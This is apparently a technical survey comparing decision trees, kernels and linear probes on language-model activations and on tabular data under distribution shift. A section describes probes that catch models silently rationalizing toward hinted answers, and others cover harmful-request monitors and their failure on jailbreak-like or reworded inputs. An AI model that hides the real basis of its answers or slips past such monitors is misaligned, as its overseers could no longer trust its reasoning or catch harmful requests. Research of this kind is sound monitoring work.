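Take two classes whose means are 4 standard deviations apart, along a direction with equal weight on all 4,096 coordinates. Each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The gap on any one coordinate is

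$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{4}{64} = 0.0625$$

With the threshold halfway between the means, accuracy is $\Phi(\text{gap}/2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The best linear probe uses the full gap of 4, so its accuracy is $\Phi(2) = 97.7\%$. The accuracy of one split is $\Phi(0.031) = 51.2\%$, barely above chance.

Making the tree deeper helps little. A tree ten levels deep has up to 1,024 leaves, but each input passes through only ten tests. Even using ten coordinates perfectly would give an accuracy of $\Phi(0.031\sqrt{10})$, or 54%.

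An ensemble does better because it combines many weak signals. If each coordinate gets its own one-split tree and the prediction is the majority vote, accuracy rises to 94.5%, because the real differences all push the total the same way while the noise partly cancels. Accuracy stays below 97.7% because each split records only which side of the cut-off a value falls on, not how far from it. Several cut-offs per coordinate would close most of that gap. Using fewer trees lowers accuracy considerably, to 78% with 1,000 trees and 60% with 100. A boosted ensemble of 150 trees, each six levels deep, tests at most 900 coordinates for any one input, which limits it to 83% here however much data it has.

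The ensemble also has to learn which class has the higher average on each coordinate. With 200 training examples per class, the difference between two class averages has a standard error of 0.1, larger than the true difference of 0.0625, so the wrong class will appear higher on about 27% of the coordinates. The table compares the resulting ensemble with a linear probe whose weights are the difference between the class averages. Logistic regression approaches this probe under a very heavy L2 penalty.

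| Classifier | 200 examples per class | 2,000 per class | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One split | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 4,096 one-split trees, majority verdict | 77% | 94% | 94.5% |
| Difference-of-means linear probe | 86% | 96% | 97.7% |

The linear probe also needs a lot of data to estimate 4,096 weights, but it uses the same examples more efficiently. The middle row overstates how well real ensembles perform, because they usually grow deeper trees. After five splits, a node holds about 125 of the 4,000 examples. At that size, the best of the 4,096 coordinates will seem to separate the classes by about 0.7 standard deviations through chance alone, about eleven times the true gap. The resulting leaf probabilities are far too confident.

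All these numbers follow from the assumptions. Real activations have correlated coordinates with unequal variances, and a label's direction need not be spread evenly.

### When the coordinates mean something

If the same gap of 4 lies entirely on one coordinate, a single split is about 97.7% accurate, and 200 examples per class are plenty to find that coordinate. The difference-of-means probe still gets 86% from those examples because it is rotationally invariant, so it can't benefit from having the signal on one coordinate. Its errors come from small random weights on the 4,095 coordinates that carry no signal. More generally, according to *TabPFN*, Ng proved that the number of examples a rotationally invariant algorithm needs in the worst case grows at least linearly with the number of irrelevant features.

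In tabular data, a column such as age or weight often has a meaning of its own. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) randomly rotated the features to test whether this helps tree-based models. Neural networks had performed worse than the tree-based models before the rotation, but performed better after it. Dropping the less important half of the features before rotating reduced the damage, which fits the idea that rotation hurts by mixing useful columns with useless ones. *Back To The Roots* (2023) applies the same reasoning to particle physics, where the original axes are physical quantities, and predicts that boosted trees will break down under a random rotation while neural networks keep most of their performance.

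Whether a decision tree suits activations depends on whether their coordinates resemble the columns of a table. This varies with where in the model a builder takes the activations, and the builder can also change the coordinates before fitting the tree.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites an activation as a much longer vector with mostly zero entries. Its encoder computes the long vector, and its decoder reconstructs the activation from it. The training loss penalises both reconstruction errors and non-zero entries. The long vector's entries are called features, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to a single recognisable concept.

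Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared how well XGBoost and logistic regression tell AI-written text from human text using such features. They used 16,384 features at each of four layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, and kept each feature's highest value over a document. They also fitted both classifiers to gram2vec, a set of more than 930 hand-made linguistic features such as punctuation marks and parts of speech. They trained the classifiers on COLING, a large collection of human and AI text, and tested them on held-out documents from the same pool and on three other test sets. The table gives AUROC for the autoencoders without further training.

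| Features and classifier | Same pool | COLING devtest | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic, logistic regression | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Linguistic, XGBoost | 0.931 | 0.820 | 0.815 | 0.835 |
| Autoencoder, logistic regression | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Autoencoder, XGBoost | 0.989 | 0.957 | 0.929 | 0.963 |

On the autoencoder features, XGBoost gained a little in-distribution, but lost on two of the new test sets and gained on the third. On the linguistic features, it gained 0.112 in-distribution but only 0.019 to 0.060 on the new test sets, so much of the gain was specific to the training pool. The new test sets also share some domains with the training data, such as arXiv abstracts, and the gain might be even smaller with less overlap.

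Dugan and colleagues conclude that the effects of the autoencoder features mostly add up, with few important interactions, while the linguistic features interact strongly. The claim about linguistic features is less certain, because XGBoost can also fit a nonlinear effect of a single feature, for instance by flagging texts with either very few or very many commas. This could account for some of its gain even without interactions.

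The trees did well on the autoencoder features, although there were 65,536 of them. XGBoost used 150 trees with a maximum depth of six, the same size that reached at most 83% on the evenly spread signal. The logistic regression had an L1 penalty strong enough that only about 100 features contributed to a typical document's score, and it still ranked documents well, so a modest number of these coordinates evidently carry most of the signal. Dugan and colleagues didn't fit XGBoost to the raw activations, so the experiment doesn't show how trees would do on those. The experiment also doesn't show that the autoencoder helps detection in general, and the paper cites earlier work in which linear classifiers on such features did no better than ordinary linear probes.

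### Neurons and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, has two kinds of coordinates that are easy to confuse. The *residual stream* is the running sum of the layers' outputs, which passes from layer to layer. *Neurons* are the hidden units inside a layer's MLP block, a small network that takes the residual stream as input. Each neuron computes one number and adds that number times a fixed vector to the stream.

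Layers use the residual stream only through weight matrices. Apart from some details of normalisation, rotating the stream and the matrices to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged. The stream's axes therefore need not mean anything, though in practice they aren't completely arbitrary, since a few coordinates have unusually large values. Rotating the neurons would change what the model computes, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. If any raw coordinates resemble columns in a table, they are more likely to be neurons.

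For years, the evidence suggested that individual neurons often had no single meaning. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, and this was a main reason for building sparse autoencoders. Two more recent papers challenge that view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron as two separate "poles". It estimated that about 90% of poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

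The audit is preliminary, and Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages.

A linear probe gives each neuron one weight, so a weight that suits the neuron's positive pole also applies, with its effect reversed, to its negative pole. But a tree can put a cut-off above zero and ignore the negative pole. Cut-offs also suit how neurons seem to work. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

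That still leaves many active neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model must keep fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. If a label's signal spreads out in the same way, a tree on a larger model will need more splits to collect it.

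In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons write to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The neuron's output has one clear meaning, but a tree uses its activation, so a detector of hacking requests that split on this neuron could flag questions about the Bible.

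Even if every neuron had one clear, narrow role, a broad category such as "harmful request" might be spread across hundreds of neurons that each contribute a little to it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons chosen for their apparent meaning generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons look like much better inputs for a tree than the residual stream, but this evidence comes from studies of what neurons do, and it doesn't include a comparison of trees with linear probes.

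### Reusing a probe on a successor model

Rotational invariance holds only if the probe is refitted after the rotation. It doesn't protect a probe that stays fixed while the activations rotate, which can happen when a developer replaces a model with a newer version. Tsatsos's *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested this case. Tsatsos trained linear probes to detect harmful requests on the residual streams of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's instruction-tuned chat model, and a reasoning model made by *distillation*, here fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples prepared with the stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

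The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, as in "kill a Python process" and "kill a person".

In each model, the safety direction runs from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one. Distillation rotated it by 30° to 35° and instruction tuning by 17° to 34°. Under distillation, directions for unrelated properties, such as prompt length, rotated by similar amounts, so that rotation wasn't specific to safety. But AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, from base values between 0.878 and 0.931. On OR-Bench, a set of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

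Geometry partly explains why a fixed linear probe still works after the safety direction rotates. If the classes are round clouds and the direction turns by an angle $\theta$, the probe keeps $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them, which is 82% at 35°. The probes on the distilled models kept 88% to 98%. Some of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weight vector $w$, where it doesn't affect the score.

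At the default threshold of zero, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions on the base models, so the false alarms are mainly a problem for harmless requests that sound dangerous. The probes ranked prompts about as well on the distilled models as on the base models, but anyone who also reused the threshold would have blocked more legitimate requests.

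The rotation argument implies that trees can fail under distribution shift. Suppose the class means are 4 standard deviations apart along the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. A linear probe along that direction gets 97.7%, and a tree with one split on the first coordinate gets 94.5%. If the direction then turns by 35° while both classifiers stay fixed, the linear probe drops to 94.9% whichever way it turns. The tree drops to 73% if the direction turns away from the first coordinate and rises to 97.7% if it turns towards it. A tree's output depends on the particular coordinates it tests, so a shift in those coordinates can change the output even when the linear score stays the same. A large ensemble of trees should average out some of these gains and losses.

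Tsatsos tested only linear probes, so the study doesn't show how large the effect is for trees on real successors. The size of the effect may also depend on whether the tree's coordinates come from neurons or the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap conclude from one of their case studies that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining. If distillation does the same, a tree fitted to neurons could keep working on a successor where a tree fitted to the residual stream fails.

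## What do studies of tabular data show about trees, kernels and linear models under shift?

Most comparisons of trees, kernels and linear models use tables with named columns, such as age or occupation. When the data shift, tree ensembles often have the highest accuracy on the new data. But they usually have the highest accuracy on the original data too, and their accuracy drops about as much as that of other models.

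### Changes in the inputs and changes in the labels

Suppose we train a classifier on Californian census data to predict from a person's age, education, occupation and so on ($x$) whether they earn more than $50,000 ($y$). A *covariate shift* changes how common each kind of input is, $p(x)$, but not the probability of the label given the input, $p(y\mid x)$. Testing the classifier on older Californians is roughly a covariate shift. A *concept shift* changes $p(y\mid x)$. In Puerto Rico, for example, the same education and occupation may go with a lower income.

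A classifier that had learned $p(y\mid x)$ correctly for every input would still be right after a covariate shift but wrong after a concept shift, and the training data might contain no sign of the problem.

The share of positives can change too. In the data of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, 41% of people in California earn above the cut-off, against 11% in Puerto Rico. If high earners had the same mix of ages, occupations and so on in both places, and low earners did too, the log-odds of a high income would fall by the same amount for everyone:

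$$\log\frac{p'(1\mid x)}{p'(0\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(1\mid x)}{p(0\mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi'(1-\pi)}{\pi(1-\pi')}$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the shares of positives before and after the shift. The last term is −1.77 for these two places, so a person with a 50% chance of a high income in California would have a 15% chance in Puerto Rico. This is a concept shift, but it doesn't change the ranking, so only the threshold is wrong. Tabular benchmarks mostly report accuracy, which mixes ranking errors with threshold errors.

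### TableShift

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Each task holds out part of the population, such as certain schools, regions or groups of patients. The methods include three gradient-boosting libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), several neural networks, and training methods meant to withstand shift. The study tried 100 settings for each method and kept the one that did best on in-distribution validation data. The benchmark has no linear or kernel classifiers, so it can only show how trees compare with neural networks.

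The better of XGBoost and LightGBM lost between 1.25 and 34.49 percentage points of accuracy under the shift, depending on the task. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two tree ensembles and a plain neural network before and after the shift.

| Task and shift | CatBoost | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil's next answer, new schools | 94.3 → 58.4 | 93.6 → 59.1 | 93.3 → 58.3 |
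| College completion, new types of college | 95.7 → 88.5 | 93.9 → 82.2 | 94.7 → 84.5 |
| Home-loan repayment, new risk level | 72.7 → 58.2 | 64.7 → 42.1 | 73.4 → 53.8 |
| Food stamps, new region | 84.9 → 82.5 | 83.6 → 80.8 | 84.1 → 81.5 |
| Diabetes, new racial groups | 87.7 → 83.3 | 87.6 → 83.3 | 87.7 → 83.2 |
| Childhood lead, new poverty level | 97.1 → 92.0 | 97.1 → 92.0 | 97.1 → 92.0 |

On the first four tasks, the neural network lost more performance than one tree ensemble and less than the other. The choice between the two boosting libraries mattered more than the choice between trees and a neural network.

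Across all tasks and methods, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy have a correlation of 0.81. In-distribution accuracy and the change in the share of positive examples together explain 99% of the variance in out-of-distribution accuracy. That leaves little for the type of classifier to explain, although some of the fit arises because certain tasks are harder for every method. The methods designed for robustness lost less accuracy under shift, but mainly because their in-distribution accuracy was lower.

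Some of the accuracy losses come from a change in the share of positives, not from how a decision rule extrapolates. On the childhood-lead task, all twelve methods with results had 97.1% accuracy before the shift and 92.0% after it. The share of positives also changed by 5.1 points, so these methods almost certainly predicted a low lead level for nearly every child. On the home-loan task, the accuracy of several methods fell from 74.5% to 43.1%, a drop that again equals the change in the share of positives.

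The choice of tasks also puts trees at a slight disadvantage. Gardner and colleagues kept only shifts that hurt well-tuned baselines, and when there were several plausible ways to split the data, they chose the one that hurt their tree ensembles most. This selection could have excluded shifts that hurt only neural networks.

### WhyShift

WhyShift, a benchmark built by Liu and colleagues, compares logistic regression and support vector machines with a neural network, random forests, XGBoost, LightGBM and 16 methods for robustness, imbalanced data or fairness. They trained each method on data from one place or period and tested it on data from another, trying 200 combinations of settings per method.

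Liu and colleagues also estimated how much of each loss came from concept shift. Write $P$ for the original data, $Q$ for the new data, and $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ for the classifier's average error on input $x$ under each. Let $S$ be a distribution over inputs that are common in both. The increase in error then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

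The first part compares errors on the same inputs, so it measures concept shift. The other two measure the effect of changing the set of inputs. The table shows results for XGBoost, except in the last column, which shows how well accuracy on the original data predicted accuracy on the new data across all 22 methods and their settings.

| Task and shift | XGBoost's loss (points) | Share from concept shift | $R^2$ of old and new accuracy |
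|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Long taxi ride, New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident, California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger → older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

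Tree ensembles did well on the new data in six of the seven cases, but their performance dropped at least as much as that of other methods. Liu and colleagues suggest that trees may do better after the shift because they fit the original data better. The rankings also changed from one shift to the next, so no model family did best under every shift.

A revision from August 2025, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* by Wang, Liu and colleagues, extends the study to 172 pairs of datasets and 45 methods. Concept shifts were again the most common, and the robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of underlying model, such as LightGBM, mattered more than the main settings of the robust method. Neither version provides much evidence about RBF kernels, because tuning the support vector machine could select either a linear or an RBF kernel.

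The Puerto Rican case shows how concept shift can arise. Liu and colleagues found that the errors were concentrated among educated people in occupations such as management, finance and teaching, where language might affect pay. The original table had no column for English proficiency, and adding one cut XGBoost's loss from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same column made no significant difference when the new data came from South Dakota.

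It also shows that accuracy is a poor measure of ranking. Without the extra column, XGBoost was right about 72% of the time in Puerto Rico. Answering "no" for everyone would have been right 89% of the time, because only 11% of people there are high earners. Even if XGBoost missed all of them, it must also have wrongly classified at least 17% of the population as high earners. A higher threshold would have removed many of these errors, so the accuracy figures don't show whether XGBoost's ranking had deteriorated.

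The two benchmarks seem to disagree about the main cause of the losses. Gardner and colleagues found that changes in the share of positives predicted the losses best. They found no clear link with concept shift and suggested that covariate shift may explain the remaining losses. But on their measure of covariate shift, two intensive-care tasks score in the tens of billions and every other task scores below 50,000, so correlations across the 15 tasks depend heavily on those two. A change in the share of positives can also be a concept shift, as the log-odds formula shows. WhyShift's evidence is better because it directly compares errors on shared inputs.

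### When only the inputs change

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, constructed a shift that is certain to leave the correct answers unchanged, which is rare in census data. Their models predict the probability that one optimisation algorithm, CMA-ES, will do better than another, Nelder–Mead, at finding the lowest point of a given function. The models use 59 features computed from 500 sampled points of the function.

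Both algorithms compare the function's values only to see which of two points is lower. Applying a strictly increasing transformation to the values therefore leaves the search and the correct prediction the same, but it changes 23 of the 59 features. The other 36 depend only on the order of the values or on where the points are.

Tanaka and colleagues trained models on 2,400 unstretched examples and tested them on 240 other examples, both before and after stretching them. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and an $R^2$ of 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the average.

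| Model | All features, original | All features, stretched | 36 invariant features, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.834 | 0.174 | 0.429 |
| XGBoost | 0.831 | 0.167 | 0.410 |
| Neural network | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

All three models had the 36 invariant features available but still relied on the others, because those raised accuracy on the training distribution. Adding features computed from the ranks of the values didn't change this. A random forest that used only the rank features had an $R^2$ of 0.62 after stretching, but one that used both the rank features and the original ones had 0.16. Also training on stretched copies raised the combined version's $R^2$ from 0.24 to 0.63 on four other kinds of stretching.

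Stretching a column wouldn't affect a refitted tree, but these trees were not refitted. The stretching was also applied to the function's values, which can change the columns in more complicated ways.

The study didn't test linear or kernel models, and its evidence comes from only 24 types of function. When Tanaka and colleagues allowed for the choice of functions, the neural network's drop was still clear, but its disadvantage against the invariant features was not (95% interval −0.10 to 0.62). When they left out a whole type of function during training, the neural network's $R^2$ was negative in every condition, even with rank features and stretched copies, so protection against one known change in the inputs didn't carry over to new types of function.

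### An RBF kernel against boosted trees

*TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?*, by Zhang, Tan and colleagues, compares TabPFN, a neural network for small tables, with XGBoost and with kernel ridge regression using an RBF kernel. Kernel ridge regression has the same form of score as an RBF classifier but predicts a quantity. The comparison uses two datasets, one on the noise of aircraft wing sections (1,503 rows, five features) and one on the strength of concrete (1,030 rows, eight features).

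They trained on 70% of the rows and created a covariate shift by resampling the rest. They drew each row with probability proportional to $\exp(x^\top\beta)$, where $x$ is the row's standardised features, so some combinations of features became more common. The table gives the mean squared error after two such shifts on each dataset, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Dataset and shift | RBF kernel | RBF kernel, penalty chosen on test labels | XGBoost | TabPFN |
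|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing noise, first | 14.12 | 12.60 | 11.64 | 3.11 |
| Wing noise, second | 8.99 | 8.47 | 3.57 | 1.65 |
| Concrete, first | 97.23 | 47.54 | 5.73 | 2.56 |
| Concrete, second | 120.60 | 61.12 | 7.80 | 4.95 |

The kernel did much worse than XGBoost in three of the four cases, though the difference in the first could be noise because XGBoost's error there has a standard error of 3.93. This is weak evidence that kernels are fragile under shift. The study gives no errors on unshifted data, so the kernel may have been just as far behind without the shift. The kernel's training procedure also splits the training data in half. It fits a model to one half and uses that model's provisional labels to choose the penalty for fitting the other half. On the concrete dataset, a better penalty alone would have halved the kernel's error.

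The test rows also come from the same pool as the training rows, so this shift mostly changes how often each region appears and requires little extrapolation. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Tan and colleagues fitted curves to points between −1 and 1 and predicted as far as ±4.5. Predictions from Gaussian process regression, another kernel method, quickly returned to zero outside the training range, much as the RBF formula implies. TabPFN's predictions stayed near the last training value, which is closer to how a tree behaves.

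### How far this carries over to activations

The high accuracy of tree ensembles on tables probably doesn't carry over to model activations. If trees do better on new tables because they fit the original ones better, their advantage depends on linear models fitting poorly. The Californian income data have 20,000 training rows and nine features, or over 2,000 rows per feature, and a weighted sum of nine features can easily miss real structure. Shire and Kim, however, fitted their probes to 3,200 prompts, fewer than the 4,096 coordinates of a Mistral-7B activation. With no more examples than coordinates, a flat boundary can separate almost any set of training points, whatever their labels, so the difficulty for a linear probe is choosing among the many boundaries that fit. Trees also benefit from columns that are meaningful individually, which activations lack, at least in the residual stream.

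The results for the RBF kernel are even harder to apply to activations, because distances behave differently with thousands of coordinates. For eight independent, standardised features, the squared distance between two random rows averages 16, with a standard deviation of 8. For 4,096 such coordinates, it averages 8,192 with a standard deviation of 181, only 2% of the average, so almost every training point is about equally far from a new input. A narrow kernel then gives nearly all of them similarities close to zero, while a kernel wide enough to include them gives them nearly equal similarities and behaves much like a linear probe. Real activations have correlated coordinates, which weakens this effect, but we can infer little about which of these behaviours a kernel probe will show from a kernel's error on eight columns of concrete data.

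The finding that models with higher starting accuracy don't lose less accuracy under shift is more likely to hold up. It held for several kinds of model and many kinds of data, and it is consistent with the results for Dugan and colleagues' text detectors, where XGBoost's lead on linguistic features shrank on new data but didn't disappear.

The lesson about shortcuts should also apply to activations, because any classifier fitted only to in-distribution data will use a spurious feature if that improves the fit. But the remedy of dropping unreliable columns doesn't transfer directly. Tanaka and colleagues could work out from the definitions which 23 features would change. In activations, information about a prompt's style may be spread over thousands of coordinates that also carry information about its meaning, so deleting a few coordinates would leave most of the style information in place.

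It is less clear whether concept shift is as common for activations as for tables. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that concept shift is common in tables because of missing variables and hidden confounders, and contrasts tables with images, which people label consistently. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument about language, where the words usually contain most of what the label depends on.

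That argument applies to someone who reads the whole text, but a probe gets only an activation. Suppose the pooled activation for a question about explosives barely reflects whether it comes from a chemistry exam. The share of harmful requests among prompts with that activation will differ between a set of exam questions and a set of jailbreaks. The missing context has the same effect as the missing column for English. Datasets can also have different labels for the same borderline request, which is a concept shift even if the activation contains everything relevant.

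WhyShift's method for separating the two kinds of shift would be hard to apply to model activations, because it needs inputs that are common in both datasets. Activations have thousands of coordinates, so a classifier could probably tell most pairs of text datasets apart almost perfectly, leaving very few shared inputs on which to compare errors.

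## On new datasets, do nonlinear probes lose more than linear ones?

Two studies directly compare the losses of nonlinear and linear probes, with opposite results. In Dugan and colleagues' work on AI-written text, XGBoost lost more AUROC than logistic regression on all three new test sets. On the autoencoder features, XGBoost lost 0.026 to 0.060, while logistic regression lost 0.009 to 0.029. The difference was larger on the linguistic features. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) compared a kernel method with two linear probes on activations, and the kernel method lost the least. A probe can lose more simply because it started higher, so it helps to know how much nonlinear probes gain before any shift.

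### The gain before any shift

Kantamneni and colleagues trained five kinds of probe on activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, taken at the last token of each text. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising spam or telling whether an athlete plays basketball. The probes were logistic regression, logistic regression on the leading principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), nearest neighbours, XGBoost, and neural networks with up to three hidden layers. They trained each probe on at most 1,024 examples per task and chose its hyperparameters from ten settings. Plain logistic regression most often had the highest AUROC.

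The small training sets probably helped the linear probe. An activation in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 coordinates, far more than the number of examples, so a linear probe can usually fit the training data perfectly. A nonlinear probe can only do better by choosing a better rule among the many that fit. XGBoost was further limited because it used at most 250 trees of depth five, which could test no more than 1,250 coordinates for any one input.

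A larger ensemble with more data did better. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained probes to predict whether a program written by a language model would pass its tests. The probes used the model's final-layer activation at the last token of the code. Across four models and two benchmarks, the AUROCs of XGBoost and a network with two hidden layers differed by at most 0.02. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic programming problems, XGBoost scored 0.903 and the network scored 0.906.

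That is a good result for trees on the residual stream, whose individual coordinates need not mean anything. The signal may be concentrated in relatively few coordinates, or the ensemble may have been large enough to combine a signal spread across many. Klassert trained on about 5,700 programs and allowed up to 500 trees. At XGBoost's default depth of six, that is up to 3,000 tests per input, compared with only 2,048 coordinates in Qwen3-Coder's activations. Klassert didn't fit a linear probe, so we can't tell whether either nonlinear probe did better than a linear one would have.

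Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, compared a kernel method with a linear probe. They gave three language models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The probes had to detect when a model chose the hinted answer but would have answered differently without the hint. The linear probe was ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum to the labels by least squares with an L2 penalty. The kernel method had the higher AUROC in most combinations of model, dataset and hint, especially when the probe used activations from before the model began to reason. Ridge regression was better for Llama-3.1-8B after it had finished reasoning. They tried 18 settings for the kernel and five for ridge regression, which may account for a little of the kernel's lead. Each probe's training and test questions came from the same dataset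 and used the same type of hint, so these results don't show how either probe performs under distribution shift.

Beaglehole and colleagues tested the same kernel method on three benchmarks for harmful, toxic and untruthful text, again with three models. Among single-layer probes, the kernel was best or tied for best in five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. It did well on AgentHarm, which covers harmful requests to AI agents. But on ToxicChat, linear regression beat it for all three models, by 0.045 to 0.082 in F1 (a score that combines the share of positives caught with the share of flagged examples that are truly positive).

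Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, treating linear probes as unsuitable for later layers. They first tried ridge regression on every layer of their models. It worked in the first half of each network but fell below chance after that. They concluded that the later activations relate to the labels nonlinearly and switched to a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which stayed accurate.

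Their explanation doesn't account well for the result. A linear probe that finds no signal should score at about chance, so a score below chance suggests that something went wrong in the fitting. A language model picks its next token by normalising the last layer's activation and multiplying it by a matrix, so when the model is about to give the right label, a weighted sum of the normalised activation can recover that label. Mirtaheri and Belkin's ridge regressions also used the last layer, and for Llama they sometimes beat the kernel. Pecher and colleagues didn't try logistic regression, and they tested only in-distribution. Their experiment is therefore a reason to check how one fits a linear probe, but weak evidence that later layers need a nonlinear probe.

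### Eight shifted datasets, with linear probes only

Kantamneni and colleagues normally chose the probe for each task by its performance on validation data. This doesn't work under distribution shift, because the validation examples come from the old distribution, and the probe that does best on them may not do best on the new one. For their shifted tests, they therefore fixed two probes in advance: logistic regression on the activations and logistic regression on the features of a sparse autoencoder.

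They trained probes on eight of their tasks as usual and tested each on 300 shifted examples. Two test sets, for judging grammar and logical entailment, came from GLUE-X, a collection of deliberately harder versions of standard language tasks. Three contained sentences in another language. The other three asked about historical figures but altered the spelling or form of the names, or replaced the people with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the raw activations usually did better than the autoencoder probe.

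The experiment shows how a probe can fail when it depends on very few coordinates. It doesn't rank XGBoost, nearest neighbours or neural networks under shift, because both probes compute a weighted sum and differ only in the inputs to that sum.

The clearest case is recognising sentences that contain the phrase "living room". One autoencoder feature, which an automatic labelling method described as mentions of living rooms or parlours, had an AUROC of 0.99 by itself. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. They also compared the feature's response to the phrase in English and 15 other languages, and found it most active in English and completely inactive in French. The description was accurate for English text, but the feature evidently detected an English expression more than the idea of a living room.

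A decision tree fitted to these features would be especially vulnerable. The greedy algorithm would split on this feature first because it separates the training data almost perfectly, which would leave later splits almost nothing to improve. In French, most of the sentences about living rooms would then go down the wrong branch. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty tends to share the weight among coordinates that carry the same information, and some of them may still work in French. This contrast is an inference from how the two methods fit their rules, since Kantamneni and colleagues didn't fit trees to the features.

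They also checked whether the autoencoder probes failed because of spurious features. For three of the tasks, they took the eight features that differed most between the classes, had a language model rank them by relevance, and dropped the less relevant ones. Keeping only the top feature raised AUROC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on the entailment task, but pruning didn't help on the third. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. Relevance was also hard to judge from the features' descriptions. The feature that did best on the French sentences (AUROC 0.65) was described as being about laboratory equipment, and the language model had ranked it last.

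Linear probes on raw activations can still learn spurious features. One of the 113 tasks is to tell ChatGPT's answers from human ones. In that dataset, ChatGPT's text more often ends in a full stop and human text more often ends in a space, and the logistic regression learned this difference. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran it on more than 2.5 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. On three news-classification tasks, a single feature that seemed to track text length had an AUROC of about 0.99. A probe can score well on tasks like these by using a shortcut, so the in-distribution ranking of the five probes is a poor guide to which would still work on a new dataset.

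### Boosted trees on a new kind of program

Klassert's transfer experiments used only XGBoost, so they address only the nonlinear half of the question. Klassert trained a probe on each of two benchmarks that need different skills and tested it on both. LiveCodeBench has self-contained algorithmic problems, while BigCodeBench problems require programs that use software libraries correctly. The table gives AUROC for the version of BigCodeBench with short instructions.

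| Model that wrote the programs | LiveCodeBench, trained there | LiveCodeBench, trained on BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench, trained there | BigCodeBench, trained on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.903 | 0.824 | 0.684 | 0.648 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.861 | 0.734 | 0.653 | 0.597 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.891 | 0.777 | 0.641 | 0.584 |
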